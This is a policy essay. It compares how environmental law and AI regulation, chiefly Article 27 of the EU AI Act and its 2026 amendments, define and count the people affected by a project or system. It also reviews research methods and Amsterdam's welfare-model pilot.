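- British regulations, which carry over the EU directive, require an assessment of a project's "direct and indirect" significant effects. NEPA refers only to "reasonably foreseeable" effects, and the word "indirect" was in the regulations that the White House withdrew.
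- The directive asks about the effects of a "project", meaning the works themselves. NEPA asks about a proposed "agency action", which makes it more natural to ask what that agency controls.
- A British planning authority can refuse permission for a wide range of reasons, so Surrey could have acted on what it learned. The Utah railway's regulator, in Sotomayor's reading, could not.

Differences in legal wording only partly explain why the UK and US courts reached different results. Legal Planet argues that "reasonably foreseeable" effects naturally include what other people will predictably do, so a US court could have read the 2023 text as the D.C. Circuit had read the earlier law. The UK judges were also willing to decide for themselves what counts as an effect, while the US majority mostly left that to the agency.

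Leggatt's rule is limited too, because he distinguished oil, which people will almost certainly burn, from a material such as steel, which may end up in many products whose emissions nobody can sensibly predict. In January 2025 a Scottish court relied on the ruling to set aside government consents for two North Sea fields, Rosebank and Jackdaw, but it let work continue while ministers decided again.

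*Finch* is of limited help to people who live near a refinery. Carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever the oil is burned, so Surrey could calculate the total emissions without knowing where the oil would go. But soot and benzene harm people near the refinery that emits them. To count those people, an assessor has to know which refinery will take the oil and how much more it will process as a result, and a company that sells into a large market may be unable to provide that information.

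## What AI laws ask about affected people, 2024 to 2026

A company that sells AI software often can't know whom its product might harm, because that depends on who buys it and what for. The EU's 2024 AI Act addresses this by requiring the deployer, the organization that uses the system, to identify those people. A benefits office, for example, knows whose claims it handles, even if its software supplier doesn't.

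Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires certain deployers to make a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they first use a high-risk system, meaning one in a sensitive area such as education, hiring, credit, welfare benefits or policing. Legislators have postponed the start of this duty to December 2027, so nobody has had to comply yet.

### Which deployers have to make the assessment

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a European Commission page with the wording of 2024, the duty binds three kinds of deployer:

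- bodies governed by public law, such as a ministry or a city council
- private organisations that provide public services
- organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, are exempt.

Except for credit and insurance, the duty depends on who deploys the system, not on how it affects people. If a city council and a supermarket chain screen job applicants with the same software, the council has to make the assessment and the supermarket does not, although a rejected applicant loses as much in either case. The supermarket may still owe a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but that covers only people whose data it processes. Treating the state differently makes some sense because people cannot claim state benefits elsewhere, but job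 seekers in a town with one large employer also have little choice.

### Six elements and one list of people

A deployer has to describe six things:

1. the process in which it will use the system
2. the period of use and how often it will use the system
3. the "categories of natural persons and groups likely to be affected" by that use in the specific context
4. the specific risks of harm to those categories, taking into account what the provider has disclosed
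5. how humans will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The third element, point (c), limits two of the later ones. The fourth covers only the categories the deployer listed under point (c), and the sixth covers only the risks described under the fourth. If a benefits office leaves a group off its list, it does not have to look for harm to that group or plan a remedy.

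Point (c) is worded fairly broadly. It can include indirect stakeholders, such as the children of a claimant who loses housing benefit, because it isn't limited to people the system scores or people in the deployer's records. But it concerns people affected by the system's *use*, so it probably excludes neighbours of the data centre where the provider trained the model and the workers who labelled the data.

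Article 27 also doesn't specify how finely a deployer has to divide people into groups. Suppose a council's software wrongly flags 800 of 40,000 housing benefit claimants, or 2 percent. The council could treat all claimants as one category and report only that figure. But 5,000 of them might have wages that change from month to month, and the software might wrongly flag 500 of those, or 10 percent. The rate for the other 35,000 would be under 1 percent, and the single figure would hide the difference. The article doesn't require a comparison population either, so the council wouldn't have to check whether claimants with irregular wages fare worse than the rest.

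The provider's information may not help much with this. Providers must describe, where appropriate, how well a system performs for the groups it is meant to be used on. That might show the problem with people who have irregular incomes, if the provider has tested for it, but it won't show anything about their children.

In similar cases a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment the provider has already made. This saves work, but it fits poorly with the requirement to consider the specific context. A town where a tenth of claimants speak little of the national language could copy its list of affected people from a town where nearly everybody speaks it. How much harm this does will depend on how strictly regulators read the word "similar".

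### Consultation, which lawmakers left to the preamble

Article 27 doesn't require a deployer to consult the people it lists as affected. Consultation comes up only in the act's preamble. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 96*, deployers "could involve" representatives of groups likely to be affected, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate and particularly in the public sector. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties, and "could" is weaker than the "should" in the preceding sentence, which covers telling the regulator about the results.

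The version the European Parliament voted for in June 2023 was much more demanding. Nearly every deployer of a high-risk system, including supermarkets, would have had to make the assessment. Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms would have had to involve representatives of the people likely to be affected, as far as possible, and give bodies such as equality authorities and consumer agencies six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not find a way to reduce the risks would have had to refrain from using the system, a stricter requirement than NEPA's.

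Parliament also proposed defining an "affected person" as anyone "subject to or otherwise affected by an AI system", alone or as part of a group. The final act uses the term without defining it. In the article on the right to an explanation, it means someone about whom the deployer has made a decision. A claimant therefore has a right to ask why her benefit stopped, but her children do not, even if the deployer has listed them under point (c).

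Parliament's version would have been better for most affected people, but deployers could still have overlooked some groups. They would have consulted representatives of the people they had identified, so a group they missed would have had to rely on an equality authority to notice the omission.

Point (c) is worded very similarly to the definition of the "public concerned" in European environmental law. Members of that group can comment and usually go to court, whereas the people a deployer lists are only recorded on a form.

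### Who sees the form

The deployer sends its completed form to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act, but doesn't need the authority's approval before switching the system on. Public authorities must also put a summary of their findings in an EU database, which is open to the public except for the parts on policing, migration and border control. Banks and insurers don't have to publish anything.

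Anyone who thinks a deployer has broken the rules can complain to the regulator. Unlike a plaintiff in an environmental case, a complainant need not show an injury or an interest. But the regulator decides what to do with the complaint, and a borrower who has never seen the bank's assessment is unlikely to know that it left her out. The act's main list of infringements, for which fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not the FRIA duty in Article 27. Countries can set their own penalties for a missing or careless FRIA, but some may not.

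### What changed in 2026

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act, moving the date Article 27 applies from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the preamble, the date was moved because technical standards were late, countries had been slow to set up regulators, and keeping the old date could have raised costs significantly.

Those reasons apply better to companies that build AI systems, which need technical standards to prove that their products comply. A council can work out whom its software might harm without a technical standard, but it needs a regulator to send the form to, and the official template was not ready either.

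The rules cover a system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards, so the delay also exempts products that reach the market in the 16 months between the old date and the new one, unless they change in that way. According to the preamble, the exemption extends to later units of the same type and model. A bank that buys a credit-scoring product in 2028 might therefore escape the FRIA if the vendor began selling it in 2027 and hasn't changed it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, so this gap mostly affects borrowers and insurance customers.

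The amendment also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA required by data protection law. Under the old wording, if a DPIA already met some of Article 27's obligations, the FRIA had to "complement" it, which a deployer could have read as meaning that the FRIA need only fill the gaps. Now the deployer may refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA.

Borrowing from a DPIA is sensible for the description of the software, because it avoids writing the same thing twice. It is riskier for point (c), because a DPIA is about data subjects, and some affected people may not be data subjects. For example, some people might stop claiming a benefit they are entitled to because they fear a false accusation of fraud, and there may be no file on them. The new text lets a deployer borrow a section only if it already meets the obligation in Article 27. A list of data subjects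 often won't meet it, but somebody at the regulator would have to notice.

In a smaller change, the amended Article 77 has bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the deployer if necessary and without undue delay. These bodies can still approach the deployer directly where another law gives them that power. Otherwise they now depend on the market surveillance authority's cooperation, although they are probably the outsiders best placed to notice that an assessment has left out a group.

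### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights helped to prepare it. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes a questionnaire that follows the structure of Article 27, so its question about people corresponds to point (c). A draft explanatory notice covers topics including which deployers need an assessment, when they must make it and how their duties relate to the provider's. The Commission plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

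Anyone can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to try the form on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. If too many apply, it will choose a balanced mix of sectors, uses, countries and sizes of organisation. The trial should show whether officials can fill in the form, but it will not show whether they list the right people unless somebody also asks the people they use the systems on.

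The template will matter more than most such forms because the law gives deployers little other guidance on whom to include. Article 27 does not require deployers to consult anyone, and the template cannot add that duty. But a field where deployers record whom they spoke to, or why they spoke to nobody, would at least give regulators evidence. So would a separate line for people the system affects but does not score.

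### A data protection form with a field for omissions

Data protection has a model for this in the EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026). The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted the template in March and took comments on it until June. The EDPB says that after it finalises the template, national authorities will adopt it as their only form or as a "meta-template" with which their own forms must be compatible.

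The board's form keeps the GDPR's condition that organisations seek data subjects' views only "where appropriate", but adds a field for explaining why their participation was inappropriate or impossible. Another field covers the scope of the assessment, including what the organisation left out and why. US judges similarly expected FERC to give a reason for the boundary it chose at Brownsville. People outside the organisation may not get to read the reason, because the form lets the organisation leave the box for publishing the DPIA unticked.

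The form is also limited to harm to data subjects. In the part on proportionality, the organisation weighs the processing's benefits "for the data subject and collectively" against its impact on data subjects alone. A council could count the money its fraud software saves for all taxpayers as a benefit, but the form has no place to record harm to people whose data the software doesn't process.

The Commission's research department had a separate note prepared for scientists who apply for EU grants. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, May 2026) sets out a method for assessing AI projects and includes a section on participation. The note is not official EU guidance and creates no obligations, though Mantelero describes the method as aligned with the AI Act.

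The researcher rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how serious it would be and how hard it would be to repair (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The note rules out numerical scores and averaging across rights. This improves on Canada's questionnaire, which gives a single score, because under Mantelero's method a severe effect on disabled applicants' right to equal treatment stays visible however well the project protects everyone's privacy.

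Mantelero also explains why a DPIA is a poor substitute. It covers all rights in theory, but according to the note, in practice "attention paid to fundamental rights other than data protection is limited". If so, deployers who copy their DPIAs into the new FRIA will give those other rights limited attention there too.

Unlike deployers under Article 27, grant applicants submit their work to ethics reviewers who can send it back. Under the note's checklist, these reviewers should request an assessment if a proposal lacks one.

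### Outside the AI Act

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, many of them outside the EU, finished its own assessment method, HUDERIA, in November 2024. The method is voluntary and accompanies the Council's treaty on AI. Assessors first look for risk factors in the system's context, design and use. They engage stakeholders as appropriate, to learn who might be affected and to check their own understanding of the harm, then rate the risks and plan how to reduce them. Because engagement comes first, someone outside the organisation could in principle correct the list of affected people before the risks are rated. The treaty itself is less demanding, requiring parties to have measures that consider, "where appropriate", the perspectives of stakeholders, particularly people whose rights may be at stake.

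ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, is for any organisation that develops or uses AI. It covers effects on individuals, groups and societies, and distinguishes between directly affected parties and other interested parties. That makes it broader than a DPIA, but it is guidance, so a company can't be in breach of it.

US federal agencies must follow the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21, which replaced a 2024 version in April 2025. It treats a system as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. For these systems, agencies must write an impact assessment and, where appropriate, consult "end users and the public" and offer people a human review or an appeal. The 2024 version named "affected communities" as the people to consult. The change matters because the end users of a benefits system can be the caseworkers,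 and an agency that consulted only them would miss the people affected by the system's decisions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements for a particular system.

Colorado took a narrower approach in the general AI law that it passed in 2024 and postponed in 2025. Deployers were to assess whether a system risked discriminating against legally protected groups. Consumers were to be able to appeal adverse decisions, but the law did not require anyone to consult them beforehand.

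| | Whom must the assessor identify? | Whom must it consult? | Who can object, and to what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected by the use | Nobody | Anyone can complain to the regulator about a breach |
| EU data protection form | Categories of data subjects | Data subjects where appropriate, with a reason if not | Data subjects can complain to the data protection authority |
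| HUDERIA | People whose rights the system may affect | Stakeholders, as appropriate | Nobody, as the guide is voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Direct and other interested parties | Nobody, though it offers guidance | Nobody, as the standard is voluntary |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No set list of groups | End users and the public, where appropriate | People can appeal against a decision about them, where appropriate |
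| Colorado's law, as passed in 2024 | Groups that discrimination law protects | Nobody | Consumers could appeal against a decision about them |

The methods that search most widely for affected people are voluntary. Binding rules mostly let people object to a decision about themselves or report a breach, and no column of the table includes a right to comment on a draft. A person who can appeal only her own refusal has no good way to show that the system refuses too many people like her.

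### How much to demand of deployers

Lawmakers kept the duty light mainly because of cost. The preamble to the 2026 amendment states that the compliance burden was heavier than they had expected and that most EU companies are small or medium-sized. Expertise is also a problem. Technology's Legal Edge's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments under the EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's commentary, warned that not all deployers would be able to assess the risks fully, and that few methods translate a technical description into an analysis of rights. The forms can also be long, and one combined *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* is 64 pages when blank.

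This is a real difficulty for a town hall with a dozen staff, but it is less convincing as a reason to leave out consultation, because listing and asking people is a small part of those 64 pages. Software should also make the rest easier. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Catalan data protection authority released a free program in October 2026 that rates the risk to each affected right. Such tools could cause a problem if they supply a ready-made menu of affected groups, since every deployer would then tend to choose from the same menu and overlook the specific context.

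An organisation's size is also a poor guide to how many people it can harm. A lender with 15 employees might score 200,000 applicants a year, while a large public hospital might use a high-risk system on 300 patients. If the aim is to spare deployers whose systems do little harm, the number of people affected and the severity of the harm would be better tests than the number of employees.

Parliament's six weeks for comments would have come only once per system, which weakens the argument about speed. Article 27 applies to the first use, and afterwards the deployer only has to update information that has gone out of date. For a council that will use the software for years, six weeks is a short delay. It could matter in an emergency, but an exception could deal with that.

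Consumer and human rights groups have pressed for more. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), a paper on the website of the Spanish consumer federation CECU, describes the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements beyond submitting the form. ENNHRI (2025), the network of Europe's national human rights institutions, welcomed the duty to carry out a FRIA, published ten recommendations for making it effective, and argued that its members were particularly well placed to advise on it.

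A better objection to heavy consultation is that it could exhaust the people it is meant to help. If 300 councils buy the same software and each writes to the same disability charity, the charity will answer a few at best. Consulting nationally on the parts that are the same everywhere would reduce the load, but each council would still have to find out who is different in its own town. The easiest way to do that may be to publish the list of affected groups a few weeks before the system goes live. The deployer has to write the list anyway, and anyone missing from it could say so while there is still time to change the plan.

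## Tests of ways to find the people affected, 2022 to 2026

Publishing a list of affected groups helps only if the list is reasonable. The European Commission's draft FRIA template asks deployers for such a list, but research on how to write one is recent and mostly small-scale. Researchers have had language models draft the list, asked lay people to imagine the harm, asked possible loan applicants what fairness requires, and counted who appears in records of past incidents. They have mostly tested whether a method gives plausible answers. Few have checked those answers against the people a real system affected, as Union Hill residents did by knocking on doors, and even fewer have examined whether a longer list changed what an organisation did.

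### Lists that a language model writes

An early tool of this kind was AHA!, which Buçinca and colleagues published in 2023. For a planned use of AI, it paired each way the system might go wrong with each group it might affect. Crowd workers and a language model then described the harm that could follow. Across five scenarios they produced more than 4,000 descriptions, and the two sources together gave more varied examples than either did alone. This is a good reason to mix sources, but it doesn't show which groups both of them missed.

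In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, draft the list of people affected as well. They wanted developers to think about harm before committing to a design. They gave GPT-4 a worked example about a bank that uses AI to decide on loans, including a list of the bank's stakeholders. Then they asked who the stakeholders would be if a company replaced its HR manager with an AI system that screens job candidates.

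GPT-4 named 13. Six of them shape the system: the company, its executives, the developers or vendors, in-house data scientists, hiring managers with any remaining HR staff, and regulators. The other seven are mainly on the receiving end:

| Group that GPT-4 listed as affected | Similar group in the bank example? | Kept for the survey? |
|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Yes, loan applicants | Yes |
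| Applicants from marginalised groups | Yes, women and ethnic minorities | Yes |
| Society at large | Yes | No |
| Families or dependents of applicants | Yes, family and friends | No |
| Other companies in the industry | Yes, other banks | No |
| Employees of the company | Yes, bank employees | No |
| Unions and advocacy groups | No | No |

This is a good list for a single prompt. It includes applicants' families, whom a data protection assessment would normally leave out, and an official who listed only applicants would have done worse. But six of the seven groups had a counterpart in the bank example, so the model was largely adapting a list that people had already written.

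The 13 entries also leave out the HR manager whom the company in the question had replaced. Past employees are missing too, although the software in the model's own scenario learns from their records. A current model would probably do better, and so might a prompt that asked it to look for gaps. Tantalaki and colleagues report no such test, and they didn't compare the list with one from people who had applied for jobs through this kind of system, so the study doesn't show how complete the list is.

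They then cut it to four groups: applicants, applicants from marginalised groups, developers and the company. They did this for clarity and to keep the survey manageable, which is reasonable. They were testing five kinds of bias in two fields, hiring and medical diagnosis, so four groups meant 40 scenarios and 13 groups in each field would have meant 130. But the cut removed everyone who could be harmed without applying for the job or being responsible for the system, and two of the four remaining groups were the parties that build and run it. Deployers filling in a form face similar pressure to shorten the list, and indirect stakeholders are the easiest people to drop.

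The survey's 251 participants were students at two European universities, mostly in computer science and similar subjects. After an hour's lecture on bias and harm, each read two short scenarios and chose up to two harms from a fixed list. The analysis pooled their answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same questions. Each combination of bias and group got 14 to 19 answers.

As one would expect, when the hiring software relied on poor proxies for ability, raters answered 13 times out of 18 that applicants would lose opportunities. But the strongest agreement in the hiring results was about the employer. When the model was too simple for its task, raters answered 15 times out of 16 that the company would lose opportunities. Anyone who prioritized harms by rater agreement would therefore start with the harm to the company.

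Tantalaki and colleagues present the results as perceptions and acknowledge the study's weaknesses. Students stood in for patients, developers and hospitals, and some picked "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios with no violence in them. Even with a loose threshold, the statistical tests found no support for a link between biased data and lost opportunities or income, probably because each combination had so few answers. The survey also left out harms to society as a whole, because they are hard to trace to one design decision.

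They suggest that policymakers could use patterns that recur across such studies to decide which groups to consult. Using the survey results alone would be a mistake, since they can cover only the groups that remained after the cut. The full list of 13 would be a better place to start.

### A list for each part of the system

*Click, Branch, Audit* (Sekwenz, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) describes a more structured tool for listing the people affected. It is designed for the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess risks to fundamental rights. The assessor divides the platform into parts, such as the recommendation system and content moderation, and records who is involved in each, whether the effect on them is direct or indirect, and how well they could cope with it.

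Considering each part of a platform separately could catch people whom a single list for the whole platform would miss. One test scenario involves AI-generated sexual images of someone who did not consent to them. That person may never have opened an account, so a list of the platform's users would leave them out, but an assessor considering content moderation would probably think of them.

Experts tried the tool in three workshops with 4, 11 and 20 participants. The largest group had eleven academics, four people from industry, four from civil society and one from a public authority. In response to feedback, the team added an explanation, with examples, of the difference between direct and indirect stakeholders. If specialists wanted that explained, a town hall official filling in a FRIA will probably need it too. The tool also includes a question about how resilient each group is. An assessor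 can seldom know this, and Sekwenz and colleagues accept that this part relies on assumptions.

In a further test, a language model completed the assessment several times, each time in the role of a different institution. As a platform's compliance team, it rated most harms to rights lower than it did in other roles. It rated financial loss higher, probably because it counted the platform's own losses in that role and users' losses in the others. As the researchers point out, simulated answers are not evidence of how real compliance staff behave. But the test did expose a flaw in the form, because a question about financial loss has to specify whose loss to count.

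### Asking people who might be affected

A list of harms or groups limits what respondents can add. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2024), in *Using Scenario-Writing for Identifying and Mitigating Impacts of Generative AI*, proposed asking people to write stories instead. Participants learn what a technology can and can't do and what makes a good story, then each write one about how the technology might affect people in the future. They can also explain the values behind their stories and suggest ways to prevent the harm. Researchers sort the stories by theme and count how often each impact comes up. They can also compare groups' concerns, for example those of developers and end users.

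The method's advantage is that a story can introduce someone nobody had listed. A writer asked about hiring software might describe a mother who depends on her son's wages, even if no researcher had thought of her. The paper describes the method, which the three researchers had developed in earlier studies, but doesn't compare its results with an expert-written list for the same system. The paper therefore gives a reason to expect fewer omissions but doesn't measure them.

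Kieslich and colleagues also explain that somebody still has to decide whose stories to collect, and that some marginalised groups may be unable or unwilling to take part. If participants read a one-sided introduction, they will write one-sided stories. The researchers doubt that companies will pay for participants and analysis unless lawmakers make them.

*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) reports a study at the University of Glasgow with the technology company Fujitsu. The researchers recruited 18 people without AI training and showed them a model that sorts loan applicants into good and bad credit risks. The researchers had built the model from a public dataset of 1,000 German applicants, with 20 facts about each. In sessions of about 95 minutes, participants said what fairness meant to them and then used a prototype to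 turn it into a test that a computer could run on the model. When the prototype couldn't express an idea, a researcher wrote the code on the spot.

The 18 participants created 47 criteria. Of these, 15 applied a standard fairness measure, such as whether good payers in two groups are equally likely to be recognised as good payers. Only 2 of those 15 compared people by age or gender, which are legally protected characteristics. One participant instead compared unskilled workers with everyone else. Another wanted protection from age bias for people over 65 as well as those under 25, although researchers who use this dataset typically protect only the young.

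Article 27 of the AI Act leaves deployers to decide how finely to divide people into groups. An assessor who checked only gender and age would have missed most of the comparisons these participants cared about. Five participants reasoned from their own disadvantages, including one who said, "I'm an immigrant. I was rejected before for that reason". Most of the others tried to imagine what someone else might face.

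Another 18 of the 47 criteria concerned how the model reaches a decision. Some participants wanted it to ignore certain facts, such as whether an applicant has a telephone. Others were happy for the bank to have a fact if it had little effect on the decision. Because of this disagreement, consulting them would not have given the developer a single definition of fairness.

The sample was small, and Luo and colleagues think that holding all the sessions in person probably made it less diverse. Twelve of the 18 participants had already had a loan approved, so most of the views came from people whom lenders accept. The researchers also assumed from the outset that the affected people were the applicants, and didn't ask who else a refusal might hurt. No lender was involved, so the study can't show whether a bank would have adopted any of the 47 criteria.

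### People in the records of past incidents

Assessors can also look up who has been harmed before. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) uses records from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and algorithms. Experts made 816 annotations over four weeks in spring 2024, each linking an incident to a type of harm and to one of nine groups of people or organisations harmed.

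Users and vulnerable groups (including women, children, disabled people and minorities) came up most often. For harms to human rights and civil liberties, the count was 40 for vulnerable groups and 39 for users. The general public had a count of 29 for social and cultural harms. The group called "subjects" had counts of zero or close to zero in nearly every category of harm.

That last result is hard to believe. "Subjects" are people, such as patients, students and immigrants, whom a system targets and who have little or no control over it. A benefit claimant flagged by a fraud model fits that definition, and the same paper cites the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which thousands of families were wrongly accused of fraud. The most likely explanation is that the labels overlap. Job and visa applicants count as users if they knowingly deal with a system, and members of minorities count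 as vulnerable groups, so an annotator could put an immigrant whose visa was refused under any of the three headings. Someone who read the counts without the definitions might conclude that people scored by AI are rarely harmed.

To rank types of harm, the study first ranked the nine groups by how serious harm to them is. The ranking it used, from least to most serious, was artists, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. The score for a type of harm is, in effect, the average position of the groups it affects. The formula gives harm to the group in position *j* a value of (2*j* − 1)/18, so harm to subjects counts for 0.17 and harm to the general public for 0.94.

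If half the recorded cases of a harm affect subjects and half affect vulnerable groups, which rank seventh and count for 0.72, the score is 0.44. If subjects and the general public swapped ranks, the same cases would score 0.83.

Vei and colleagues call their ranking of whose harm is worse illustrative and invite users to supply their own. In their tests, a few random swaps in the order barely changed which types of harm came out on top. But when they arranged the groups to produce the lowest and highest possible scores, political and economic harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86, so a thorough reordering can turn the most urgent type of harm into one of the least urgent.

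Incident records are more useful for checking a list of affected people than for producing scores. A company that has listed only applicants could search for past cases involving hiring software and see who else was harmed. A group missing from the records may still be harmed, because the records include only harms that somebody noticed, connected to an AI system and reported.

### Whom privacy professionals consult

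Researchers developed most of these methods. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra, 2026) describes ordinary practice, based on interviews with 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025. They included lawyers, consultants and data protection officers, and most had carried out dozens of assessments or more.

Twenty-one of them discussed whether they involve data subjects. Eleven said they rarely or never do. Five involve data subjects through surveys, questionnaires or focus groups, and one of these had asked people for their views on healthcare products. Six treat the employee council as representing data subjects. That makes sense for software that monitors staff, but the council can't represent customers or claimants.

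The reasons for not asking were practical. One auditor's clients "didn't see the reason to include them". Others mentioned confidentiality, or the expense when a service has millions of users. One said their form had a question about involving data subjects, but that it wasn't mandatory for every project. The GDPR's phrase "where appropriate" allows roughly this. Only five of the 26 recommended involving data subjects.

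When no outsiders are involved, the assessment depends on what people inside the organisation already know. Of the 22 participants who described how they identify risks, half relied on brainstorming, discussion or professional experience, while seven looked for possible harms to data subjects. One consultant said that just one person has data protection duties "in 99% of the cases". Several participants said that organisations often leave the assessment until late in a project, when changes are harder to make.

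A group that the assessor overlooks is unlikely to be added later. Twelve of the 26 had no explicit criteria for judging whether an assessment was good enough. Of the 21 who talked about sharing assessments outside the organisation, ten said they were not published and five reported publishing them.

Wairimu and colleagues recruited participants through their professional networks and referrals, and 19 of the 26 worked in Europe, so the figures are not estimates for the whole profession. People who agree to talk about privacy assessments for an hour probably take them more seriously than most, so ordinary practice may involve even less consultation. The team didn't check participants' accounts against the assessments themselves, so the interviews show how people might be left out but not how often it happens.

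### Amsterdam asks, and goes ahead

None of these studies follows a list of affected people through to a decision about a real system. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw came closer in 2025, when they reconstructed Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model.

The city wanted software to flag welfare applications that should be checked more closely for mistakes or fraud. Its model, Smart Check, scored applicants on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and the number of addresses they had on file, but not on nationality, gender or age. The team trained it on about 3,400 earlier investigations and tested it for bias before using it on anyone.

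Amsterdam also seems to have consulted more widely than most of the organisations in the interviews. It brought in the consultancy Deloitte, academics and critics of such systems, and went to the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council objected to the whole project. Its members worried about discrimination and wrongful suspicion, and did not accept that the city should use an algorithm to look for fraud among people asking for help. The city went ahead with a trial anyway.

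In early tests the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones, so the team reweighted the training data until the gap nearly closed. The 2023 pilot then ran for three months on the applications of almost 1,600 people. This time the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, and was no better at finding the applications that needed investigating. The city dropped it in November 2023.

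Amsterdam's list included the people most directly affected, and the city consulted their representatives early enough to change the plan. The city still went ahead with the trial despite the council's objections, and stopped it only because of the results. This is probably partly because the city could measure error rates but had no obvious way to weigh the claim that it should not be doing this at all. An assessment limited to ways of reducing harm has the same difficulty.

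The pilot found a new bias that consultation had not. After the childcare benefits scandal, people had good reason to expect that a biased fraud model would harm migrants. If the city had compared error rates only for migrants, it would have reported that the correction had worked. It found the new bias because it also checked groups that nobody had been especially worried about.

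## The environmental rules applied to one AI system

Amsterdam's pilot covered almost 1,600 applicants, and the city stopped it after three months. A city that kept such a model running would have to say how many people the model affects, and the answer would depend on which environmental rule the city applied. The following case and all its figures are invented.

A city uses a vendor's fraud model to score the 30,000 people who receive a benefit. The model flags 1,500 of them a year. Caseworkers stop a flagged person's payments for about six weeks while they investigate, and find that 1,100 of the 1,500 did nothing wrong. The training data includes the files of 3,000 former recipients. Current recipients live with about 24,000 other people, a figure the city estimates from the census because it has no data on them. Ninety caseworkers use the scores, and the vendor's model also scores 110,000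 people in other cities.

### Five counts of the same system

| Who counts as affected | Arithmetic | Total |
|---|---|---|
| People the model flags in a year | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Anyone harmed through a close causal link | 1,500 + 1,200 in their households | 2,700 |
| Data subjects | 30,000 + 3,000 | 33,000 |
| Anyone whose interests the system may affect | 30,000 + 24,000 + 3,000 + 90 | 57,090 |
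| The same, plus combined effects across cities | 57,090 + 110,000 | 167,090 |

Counting the people the city has acted against gives 1,500. The AI Act's right to an explanation works roughly this way, and so did Canada's "directly affected" test for pipelines. The 1,500 include the 400 people the city was right to suspect, but nobody who depends on a flagged person's benefit.

The count of 2,700 affected people uses the "reasonably close causal relationship" standard from the Three Mile Island case, but not its requirement of a physical change. It includes the 1,500 flagged recipients and about 1,200 people who live with them and lose income at the same time, assuming that flagged households have the average of 0.8 other members per recipient. If the model tends to flag large families, with two other people for each recipient, the total would be 4,500.

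Counting data subjects, as European data protection law does, raises the total to 33,000. This count adds the 28,500 recipients whom the model scored but didn't flag and the 3,000 former recipients. It leaves out the 1,200 household members because the city has no data on them, so a child whose mother's payments stop is among the 2,700 but not the 33,000.

All 24,000 household members count as affected if the test is whether the system may affect a person's interests, as it was for the Tiwi Islanders. So do the caseworkers, whose jobs the model changes. The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), a proposal that adapts European environmental law to software used by public authorities, also covers working conditions inside the authority. Article 27 of the AI Act probably covers most of these people, though perhaps not the former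 recipients, whose files were only used to train the model.

The last count follows the 1978 American definition of cumulative impact, which included other people's actions. It removes nobody and adds 110,000 people in other cities. An agency relying on *Seven County* could leave them out, because those cities make their own decisions. The total of 167,090 is inconsistent, since it includes household members in one city but only the people scored in the others. If households elsewhere are of similar size, counting them would add another 88,000 people.

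### Combined effects on the same people

The 110,000 probably do not belong in this city's assessment. Mines that draw on the same aquifer make each other's effects worse, but a recipient in one city does not lose more when another city uses the same model. The cities do share the risk of a common mistake. The European Law Institute calls this a systemic impact, in which a failure can do more damage because a few central systems have replaced many separate decisions. The vendor or a national regulator is better placed than any one city to study that risk.

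Christofi (2023), in *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights*, applies the environmental idea differently, by adding up the effects of several systems on the same residents. Environmental assessors of cumulative effects start with the thing under pressure, such as a lake, and list every project that affects it. Christofi proposes doing the same for rights such as privacy, because several projects that each seem proportionate may together be excessive. The EU's environmental directive already requires developers to consider a project's effects together with those of other existing or approved projects, but the GDPR does not require this in data protection assessments.

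Suppose the invented city also used one model to check housing claims and another to check childcare claims, and each of the three models wrongly flagged 1,100 of the same 30,000 people a year. If the errors were independent, about 3,200 people would be wrongly flagged at least once. If the models tended to make the same mistakes, 1,100 people might go through three investigations each. The same people are scored in both cases, but the overlap in errors changes how serious the harm is, and three separate assessments would miss this.

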